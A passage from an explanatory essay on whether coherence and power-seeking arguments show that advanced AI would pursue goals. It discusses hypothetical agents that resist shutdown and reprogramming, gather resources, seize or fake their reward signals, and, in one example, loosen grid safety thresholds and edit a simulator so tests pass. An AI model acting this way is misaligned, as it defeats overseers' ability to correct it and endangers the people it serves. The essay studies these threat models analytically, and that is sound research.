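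The result changes if utility depends only on what the agent ends up with. The fruit trader could have kept an apple and a dollar, but it ended with an apple and 97 cents. If it prefers more money to less, no utility function over final holdings makes its trades optimal. So whether coherence rules out any behavior depends on what utility is assigned to. Shah accepts that expected utility theory is more informative when utility is assigned to snapshots of the world than to whole histories. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would cover only snapshots, and such functions leave out things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

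Shah's examples of agents that are coherent but not goal-directed include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The twitching robot just has motors connected to, say, a random number generator, so it differs from a robot that wants to twitch, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot that planned to twitch as long as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply and stop anyone from switching it off. If Shah's robot breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function we construct for it gives 1 to the history in which it breaks down on Tuesday.

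Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theory of rational choice.

Shah argues that an agent's intelligence or coherence is not enough to infer that it has goals, but he does not claim that future AI systems will lack goals or be harmless. He expects that an agent that explicitly represents a utility function and acts to maximize its expected value would usually be goal-directed, because a utility function must be fairly simple to fit inside an agent. He also thinks it is worth trying to build systems that are neither goal-directed nor explicit reward maximizers.

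Shah applies the same reasoning to the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns each history a 1 or a 0 and mistakenly assigns a 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. The only harm from this error is a sore toe. The claim is plausible for errors about high-level matters, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, but few utility functions depend on such matters, and those that do are unusual.

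### Which utility functions help us predict an agent?

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019) accepts Shah's logic but argues that some utility functions are much more useful than others for predicting behavior. It is better to predict a chess program's next move by asking which move is most likely to win than by working through its source code by hand. To predict the twitching robot using a constructed utility function, you could write a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one the function rates highest. A much shorter program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the robot just as well.

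Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it, or the shortest program that predicts it, treats it as an expected utility maximizer. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. By this definition, the chess program is goal-directed and the twitching robot isn't. Fernandez expects that most systems more intelligent than us will be best predicted this way, but leaves the argument for this to another essay. If they are, Fernandez expects them to try to survive and gain computing power.

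Shah replied that the definition is too broad to support an argument for AI risk. Many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but their laptops won't take over the world. Another commenter said the definition is hard to apply to a proposed AI. To learn whether an expected utility model fits the AI, we would have to work out how it would behave, and by then we could answer directly whether it would deceive us.

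These are fair objections to using the definition as a forecast, but the definition still shows what is wrong with the constructed utility functions. We can write one down only after we know what the agent does, so we can't use it to predict anything. A utility function is informative if it is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the agent will do in a situation where nobody has yet seen it act.

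### Pressure toward coherence

Grace thinks that people often make two mistakes when they use Shah's argument. They treat the question as one of logical implication, when we want to know which kinds of behavior are more likely. They also consider only behavior, but coherence is a relation between behavior and the preferences and beliefs that produce it.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets nothing that the $5 membership didn't offer. Some utility function ranks this sequence of choices above every other. But if the program chooses by weighing a preference for better memberships against a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison,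 then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to fix this.

Grace also predicts what an agent would be like after it fixed its incoherent preferences. Suppose a creature will swap a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. A trader could repeatedly sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buy it back for ten, gaining five each time. The creature is likely to correct this by settling on a price of about twelve, and much less likely to start wanting the exact series of swaps it has already made. With a single price, it wastes less and gets more of what it was already after, so it looks more goal-directed than before. Conflicting aims cause similar waste when two people take turns driving toward different destinations and don't get far toward either.

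Grace leaves open how strong this pressure is, and humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace's summary for AI Impacts lists conditions under which an agent would correct itself. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, which may be spread over many preferences, and the likely losses have to be big enough to bother with. It has to be able to change its preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing three cents was fine because each trade was an improvement.

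Replying to Grace's essay on LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said Shah had shown that the usual notion of expected utility maximization, which infers a utility function from an agent's behavior, is wrong for understanding goals because it fits every agent. Ngo thought that arguing AIs will probably become coherent doesn't help until someone explains what coherence would mean for a real agent. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but a footnote in the essay suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again defines preferences by behavior.

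Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers. Another commenter replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should ration care as if patients had health points. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help with rationing, but thought that AI designers are in the position of the doctor building the liver.

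Grace's best answer is the essay's example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. So an internal conflict can exist without showing in present behavior, and it is likely to show when circumstances change. The example is enough to make sense of a preference that an agent fails to satisfy, but it doesn't come close to establishing the precise numbers in the theorems, so Ngo's objection still holds on that point.

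In the same discussion, Grace and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, such as one that twitches because of several conflicting urges, from one that strongly has them. Shah accepted that coherence could push the first kind of agent toward the second, though he didn't know how strongly. He had been disputing the earlier step, from "this agent is intelligent" to "this agent has goals at all".

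### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

The pressure that Grace describes exists only to the extent that incoherence makes an agent worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) that an agent can violate completeness without ending up worse off.

People who don't prefer either of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Improving one option slightly can show which. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will choose the first once it has an extra dollar. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

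The money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, exploits a gap in your preferences. You own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg, so you may accept. They then offer you the egg back for the album and a dollar. You don't prefer keeping the album, so you may accept again, and you end up with the egg and one dollar less than you had.

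But your preferences don't force you to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album, which you don't like less than the egg. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, it can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences, and no money pump for completeness can exploit it. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they are in doubt as well.

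Many writers had claimed that mathematicians have proved that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pointless losses. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, and does not involve losses. The complete class theorem does show that any policy that no other policy beats must maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

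In the comments, Shah answered with a small theorem: if an agent will pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it can avoid being money-pumped only by refusing to pay to return to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles of strict preference, and that ruling these out isn't enough to guarantee a utility function. They came to agree on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into plain English. Shah also thought that doubts about completeness repeated his own point that nothing obliges an agent to have preferences.

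A deeper reply is to treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee that acts only if all its members agree. Suppose the committee has two members and will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. The first offer is worth 3 to one member and −1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. The committee will turn down either offer, because each leaves one member worse off. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each gains 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 on average. An agent that keeps making such agreements acts more and more as if it were maximizing the sum of its members' utilities.

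Thornley replies to arguments of this kind that an agent which prefers the combined gamble can choose it without changing its preferences. Some critics doubted that adopting a policy of always choosing one thing over another really differs from coming to prefer it. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, they have a point. But the agent would still have gaps in its preferences wherever no such agreement was worth making, and designers could deliberately build agents that keep those gaps. So an agent may or may not develop complete preferences, depending on which opportunities it meets.

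### How much does exploitation matter?

Even an agent with cyclic preferences might never lose anything because of them. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales observes that successful institutions tolerate cycles. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still let their boards vote, even though they face fierce competition.

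The opportunity to exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences may seldom come up, because a would-be exploiter has to know those preferences and own the goods the agent wants. Lying to the agent or threatening it may be easier, and coherence offers no protection from either. Removing every inconsistency can require intractable calculations, and developers could put the same effort into making the AI better at finance or engineering. Bales concludes that developers' efforts and competition will probably bring advanced AI closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations where someone is likely to exploit it, but not necessarily all the way.

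### What the preferences have to be about

Yudkowsky returned to the triviality objection in 2026, in a comment on Shah's essay. He granted that an agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades fruit in circles. But he argued that both natural selection and training that grades outcomes penalize such strategies, so animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. He cited that year's break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which he thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each step could not have carried out.

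This argument about training is reasonable and may well be right. But, as another commenter replied, it has two parts. The first is that a competent enough agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways that worry people. The second is that the agent cares about outcomes. The theorems bear only on the first part. The prediction that developers will keep rewarding AIs for results on long tasks supports the second.

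The commenter illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much play money they finish with, and only want prices to match their favorite silly numbers. Anyone could easily profit from them, and they wouldn't mind. Another participant objected that these pupils would soon run out of play money, leaving coherent traders to set the prices. That is true of a market, where influence depends on how much money each player has left, but less clearly true of an AI whose developers keep paying for its electricity however it trades.

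An agent can also be good at getting results without caring about them. Suppose a trading program's only preference is to make the trades that a skilled, profit-seeking trader would make. If it can work out what those trades are, it earns as much as the trader would, and it has no reason to try a scheme the trader would never consider.

A coherent agent can also have preferences about both outcomes and actions. Suppose a cleaning robot assigns 1 to a clean room and −10 to blocking its own off switch. If the engineers come to switch it off before it has finished, letting them is worth 0 and blocking them to finish the job is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot lets them switch it off. It satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it would pay to avoid the fruit trader's mistake.

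An argument for AI risk that starts from coherence therefore needs a further premise about the agent's preferences. The agent has to care mainly about how the world turns out, over a long enough period for resources and survival to matter, and any preferences about its own conduct must be too weak to hold it back. Because this premise doesn't follow from coherence, it has to be supported by evidence about how developers train these systems, which abilities they fund, and what the systems learn as a result.

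## Which risk arguments need only preferences about the world?

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. That reason comes from the robot's preferences about the world and its ability to foresee the effects of its actions, and doesn't require anyone to send it a reward, in training or afterwards. The best-known arguments that an advanced AI would protect itself, defend its goals and gather resources work in the same way. So do several theorems about power, even though some of them mention "reward functions".

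### Survival, goals and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis is that some means would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals (things it values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom pairs this with the *orthogonality* thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. We can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict some of the means it will use.

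Take the untrained paperclip machine again, and suppose that it has a detailed model of the world and picks the plan that it expects to yield the most paperclips. It has no input for reward, but Bostrom's argument for self-preservation still applies to it:

1. The machine's final goal concerns the future.
2. If it still exists later, it will be able to do things that lead to more paperclips.
3. It foresees this and chooses its actions accordingly.

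Say the machine makes 10 paperclips a day and the factory closes in 30 days. If the engineers switch it off tonight, it will make no more. If it spends a day disabling the switch, it will make 290. It doesn't have to value its own existence to have a reason to disable the switch. If the engineers planned to replace it with a machine that makes 20 a day, it would let them, because the replacement would make 600.

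The argument for protecting goals adds only that an agent's later actions depend on its later goals. If the engineers reprogrammed the machine to make staples, it would survive but make no more paperclips. The machine judges this change by its present goal, so reprogramming looks as bad as shutdown. The agent described earlier, which scored the future by its current reward rule, avoided the user who would have corrected that rule. The paperclip machine has the same incentive without any reward rule. Bostrom considers this motive more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves and may not care which copy continues.

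He also lists exceptions. A supplier might deliver wire only to machines whose final goals include paying their debts, which gives the paperclip machine a reason to adopt that goal. An agent might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of its goals to save memory, if that part will almost never affect its decisions.

The argument for acquiring resources assumes that matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal, and that acquiring more of them yields more than it uses up. Bostrom thinks that even an agent that cares about only one planet could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that planet and to build defenses around it. The agent has less reason to acquire resources if it lacks the technology to exploit them efficiently, or if rivals already control them. Likewise, an agent with reliable advisers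 may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example of intelligence losing its use is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after settling on a rock.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. The paperclip machine guards its switch for the same kind of reason. Its engineers didn't build that reason in, and the machine would lose it if guarding the switch stopped helping it make paperclips.

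### Four rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to work out mathematically how wide the "wide range" of goals is. A small example shows the main idea.

A robot must choose between a cupboard on its left, where the door will lock behind it, and a corridor on its right, where three buttons open the kitchen, the hall and the study. It will stay forever in whichever room it picks. All we know about its goal is that it assigns each of the four rooms a utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is therefore equally likely to have the highest utility. Going left is best only if the cupboard has the highest, so the corridor is the better choice with probability 3/4.

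We can reach the same answer without probabilities by listing the 24 ways to assign the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms. The cupboard gets the 4 in 6 of them, and another room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They start with any assignment of numbers to states, permute which state gets which number, and count how many of the resulting assignments favor each option.

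They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the best result the agent could get from its current position under each of many possible goals, leave out the value of the position itself, and average the results. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

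The theorems extend this to environments with many states, loops and chance events. An option that leads to a copy of everything another option offers, and perhaps more, is optimal for at least as many of the permuted goals. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to shutdown, which designers often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run will usually do better elsewhere, because there are so many other places to end up. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning numbers to final situations make it best to avoid the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

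One of Turner's readers recalled a chess experiment with a similar outcome. Programmers had made a chess program assign random values to positions, so the values held no information about winning. Versions that looked further ahead still beat those that looked less far ahead, because they tended to reach positions where they had more legal moves.

### Rewards that nobody receives

Turner and colleagues use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, but their reward function is really a utility function over states. It assigns a number to each state, and the agent by definition chooses whatever leads to the highest total or average. The agent receives no reward signal that it could intercept, and it isn't trained. The theorems therefore concern agents with preferences about states of the world, and they don't show that anything will pursue reward. They do keep one assumption from reinforcement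 learning, that the value of a history is a sum or average over its states, which excludes preferences like those of the diner who wants variety.

Turner later made a similar criticism of his own work. In a 2023 note on one of his follow-up essays, he wrote that the essay had conflated utility with reward, and he called it practically irrelevant to alignment. His reasons included that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal.

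By then Turner and Tadepalli had dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. Their 2022 paper shows that many ways of making decisions produce power-seeking tendencies if they are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing a setting can redirect them toward different outcomes. They speculate that the reward function used in training is such a setting, because different rewards would instill different goals. In Broome's terms, reward would then be a cause of the agent's preferences, whether or not it was also an object of them.

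### When the robot cares about its own actions

Now suppose the robot at the junction cares only whether it turns left or right, not where it ends up. Each turn gets an independent utility from the same distribution, so the corridor is the better choice with probability 1/2, and the robot no longer tends to keep its options open.

This also happens if the robot cares about its whole sequence of actions. Suppose the cupboard contains three buttons that do nothing. The robot can turn left and press one of three buttons, or turn right and press one of three buttons. If each of the six sequences gets an independent utility, the best one is equally likely to start with either turn. Turner found that, in general, random goals don't favor survival over shutdown in environments without chance events if utilities attach to complete histories of actions and observations. Assigning utilities to these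 histories is also what made it possible to write a utility function for any behavior.

Now suppose the robot cares about both the room and the turn, and each utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corridor is then better with probability 0.675. If the utilities for the turn range from 0 to 10 instead, the probability falls to about 0.52. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point about a dislike of seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Agents may therefore still tend to seek power on balance, but we can no longer be certain what any particular agent will do.

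Designers, however, don't choose goals at random. If they can reliably give an agent a strong dislike of blocking its off switch, the average behavior of all possible agents is little evidence of how their agent will behave.

### Useful and pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, as Dmitri Gallow had also observed. The first is that certain means would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

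Arguments for catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to take over the world.

This gap is smaller for an agent with a single goal. The paperclip machine has no other preferences to weigh against making paperclips, so it disables the switch if doing so yields more of them. Thorstad's objection is therefore about what other preferences an agent has. He thinks it is wrong to assume that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would have preferences too crude to include any reason against doing so. Bostrom would answer that cleverness doesn't guarantee that an AI has such a reason. Both can be right, because the orthogonality thesis leaves open which preferences an AI will have.

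Thorstad also doubts that we can predict what agents will do by counting goals. A person could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts, helping is not the best act in most of the shuffled versions. But that gives us no reason to expect that a person of ordinary decency will attack her.

Thorstad's best example, which he calls Dreamland, concerns how outcomes are counted. In a version with the robot, a dormitory of 100 beds replaces the locked cupboard. The robot can never leave the dormitory, but it can settle in any bed and count sheep. If each bed gets its own independent utility, the corridor is the better choice in only 3 cases out of 103, so nearly all goals favor the dormitory. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to the dormitory, but then designers have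 an easy way to make a dangerous agent harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see that the beds are much alike, but then they can't infer much about shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

The second reply seems right. The world outside the cupboard offers more to an agent only if the agent's goals distinguish between the things it could do there, a condition the theorems leave out. Goals involving paperclips, money or scientific discoveries plausibly meet this condition, but that depends on the goals and not on the number of states.

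Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares took a different approach in 2015, which Thorstad also examines. They divide the universe into regions containing bits, and their agent assigns each region a weight. The agent can ruin a useful bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to restore a ruined bit. Suppose a useful bit is worth 1 in the region where people live and 2 elsewhere. The agent then gains 1 by ruining a bit in our region and restoring one elsewhere, and it keeps doing this while it can. This model has no reward signal, and the result doesn't depend on counting goals.

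Thorstad replies that the designers could give the human region a large weight. They could do this if they were writing the weights into a program, but it would be harder if they had to instill them by training. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also think that human preferences are too complicated for a weight on a region to capture. Even when the region has a high weight, the agent in their model uses up some of the bits there to set others as it likes.

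### Power without a ranking

Gallow found that agents with random goals favor only a few things, such as keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a tendency to disempower people, since a world with fewer people to deal with may offer fewer options.

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the link to power. His agents have a utility function over final outcomes, with no rewards along the way, and they start with random utilities that favor no outcome in advance. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. If a strong position offers every lottery that a weak one does, and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the strong one. If the strong position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, any agent that cares about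 the outcome at all will choose it, and will accept some loss or risk to get there.

Survival usually counts as power in this sense because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Free information counts too, since an agent can always ignore it.

But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome, making the other two equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

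| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, two worth 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good outcome. We can't say which position most agents would choose unless we know which kind is more common.

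Real choices usually involve trade-offs like this one, so Tarsney thinks the thesis may often be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would rank anything above this. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the thesis is much more predictive for a superhuman system that could realistically take control than for one with many rivals. He doesn't claim that AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others.

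### Objectives that leave something out

Random goals are a poor model of what developers aim for. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who tries to write an objective that captures their true preferences over outcomes but gets it slightly wrong. The agent maximizes this imperfect proxy, and it knows the environment well enough to find the policy that scores highest on it.

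Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about their designer's preferences. One is a humanoid that moves at random, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random objective, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes, so the danger in their model comes from competence.

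Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the probability that a capable agent can bring about one specific outcome, chosen to make that probability as high as possible. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 1/1,000, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits. *D* is divided by *p* because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer in effect has to supply a long list of alternatives.

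Four million bits is just half a megabyte, so the theorem is alarming only if the real figures are much larger, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The most doubtful condition is that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that one blackout is bad would then have learned nothing about any other blackout. A second version of the theorem lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups are still independent. People's preferences are much more regular than this, and a proxy that captured the regularities might need far less information. Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of generalization is unlikely to help enough, but they leave a fuller treatment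 to later work.

One example is an agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, and a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks once someone had noticed them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

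The theorem is stated in terms of a "proxy reward function", but it requires an agent that maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes. The agent does not need to receive a reward signal. An outcome can be anything except the agent's own actions. It can be test results and logs, so the theorem covers an agent that wants good-looking logs as well as one that wants a reliable power grid. The theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as copying what a person would do. It also assumes that the agent pursues the proxy, which a policy trained on that proxy may not do.

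Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker agent can be useful even with a poor proxy. They penalize the agent for straying from a harmless baseline policy. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some penalty strength give a better result than the baseline policy alone, however little information the designer can supply. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

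### Goals with limits

Beyond coherence, these arguments require:

- *Concern for future states.* The robot that cares only which way it turns has no reason to exist tomorrow.
- *Open-ended scope.* More time or more resources must keep improving the agent's prospects by enough to be worth the cost.
- *Ability to plan.* The agent has to foresee that shutdown would affect its goal, and find something to do about it. The habit robot does neither.

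Any preferences the AI has about its own conduct must also be too weak to stop it, unlike those of the cleaning robot that respected its off switch.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to every goal. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system can serve a small one. A translation program's task is to translate a given sentence, and making the program more intelligent doesn't enlarge that task. Seizing a data center to help with one sentence would waste resources. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks, including developing and monitoring other AI systems, are limited in scope and duration or can be made so.

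Giving an agent a goal about a narrow subject isn't enough to limit the resources it would use, however. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine that wanted to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Even a goal of making a fixed quantity may not be enough. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32.

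Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check halves its remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. If the agent doesn't mind using time and resources on checks and has nothing it would rather do, it never stops, and it has a use for any resources that allow more checks. If it minds each check as much as losing 0.1 percentage points, it stops after the third. To limit what such an agent does, its goal has to include a penalty for the time and resources it uses, as well as the number of paperclips.

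Some tasks that people would pay for have no natural limit. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid. Its owners could instead ask for a fixed sum by Friday and cap its spending, but these limits would help only if the system adopted them as part of its own goal.

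## Which risk arguments need an agent that pursues reward itself?

Some arguments about AI risk predict that an agent will seize the source of its rewards and defend it against the people who built the agent. These arguments work only if the agent chooses its actions because they bring the reward signal. They don't apply to the paperclip machine, which has no reward to protect.

### Dewey's agents

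Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compares agents by writing down what each one maximizes. The reward maximizer works like AIXI. For each action *a*, it estimates the probability P(h | a) of every history *h* that could follow, and it takes the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that arrive in *h*, up to the last step the agent plans for. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, scores each history with a utility function U instead:

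Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

The two agents differ over tampering if U depends on something other than reward. A reward maximizer that could rewire the cleaning robot's button would rate that plan highly because it predicts large rewards. An agent whose U counts clean rooms predicts the same rewards, but they add nothing to the plan's utility.

Whether a reward maximizer tampers also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the robot has a 0.7 probability of earning 1 point on each step it cleans. It could instead spend two steps seizing the reward signal, then earn 1 point per step for certain.

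| Steps the robot plans for | Expected reward from cleaning | Reward from seizing the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 70 | 98 |

The plans yield equal reward at 2 / (1 − 0.7), or about 6.7 steps. If cleaning produced reward 90% of the time, they would yield equal reward at 20 steps. So a reward maximizer may clean as intended through many short tasks and seize the signal in the first long one. A robot that values clean rooms never gains by seizing the signal, however long the task, because doing so cleans nothing.

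Dewey argued that even a machine that supplies its own reward would gather resources to protect its supply. If there is a 10% chance after each point that engineers take back its reward circuit for good, the machine expects 10 points in total. If locks, a spare battery and a few guard robots cut that chance to 1%, it expects 100.

Dewey wanted machines that pursue human goals, which nobody knows how to write down as a function U. He therefore proposed *value learners*, which start with many candidate utility functions and weight each by how likely it is to be the right one, given the evidence:

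Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The inner sum runs over the candidates. Because their weights depend on the history, the agent may be able to influence those weights. Everitt and Hutter's robot considered doing this by using a photograph to persuade itself that its user wanted photographs.

When Dewey discussed the paper online, one critic argued that every utility maximizer is also a reward maximizer. A physical machine needs hardware to calculate expected utility, so we can think of it as a calculator joined to a chooser that tries to raise the calculator's output. A clever enough chooser would tamper with the calculator. Dewey replied that the agent tries to bring about futures that its present utility function rates highly, not futures in which it *assigns* high utility. Its present function doesn't rate a dirty room with a broken calculator highly. His reply is right about the agent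 in the formula, but a real machine might not follow the formula, for example if its planner exploits errors in a learned scoring rule, as with the robot that considered painting its lens white.

Another reader asked how to make a machine maximize temperature rather than its perception of it. The formula alone doesn't specify how, since U depends only on actions and observations. Dewey accepted that his account of wireheading needed strengthening.

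### Agents that can edit what they see

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau took up this problem the same year in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a *delusion box* that sits between the world and an agent's senses. Along with each action, the agent can send the box a program that changes what the agent observes. The cleaning robot could use it to replace any camera image with a picture of a spotless room, or any reward with a 1.

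They consider four agents:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations alone | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many theories of its environment as possible | Not consistently, because its own fabrications teach it too little |

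The agents have to discover that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be its average reward per step for honest work. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), since the agent might earn 1 per step if there is no box. So the agent will use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). A robot that earns 0.7 per step would use it by the time it was about 77% sure the box exists.

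The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If cleaning the room takes three steps and the box can show a clean room after one, cleaning is worth 1/8 and using the box is worth *p*/2. The agent therefore uses the box when *p* exceeds 1/4.

The goal-seeking agent deludes itself too, even though it has a goal and a utility function and no reward signal. Its utility, like the reinforcement-learning agent's, depends only on what reaches its senses. For wireheading, it therefore matters whether an agent cares about its signals or about the world behind them, and describing the agent in terms of "utility" instead of "reward" doesn't change which of these it cares about.

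In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility function and the designer's. The agent's function scores histories of actions and observations, while the designer's scores the states that the world passes through. To compare the two, they calculate the designer's expected utility for each history and put both functions on a common scale.

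Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" whose box always outputs 0. If it uses the box well, it gets a reward of 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise, which is the utility function of an agent that only wants to survive. The agent can still watch for threats because it falsifies only its reward, not its other observations.

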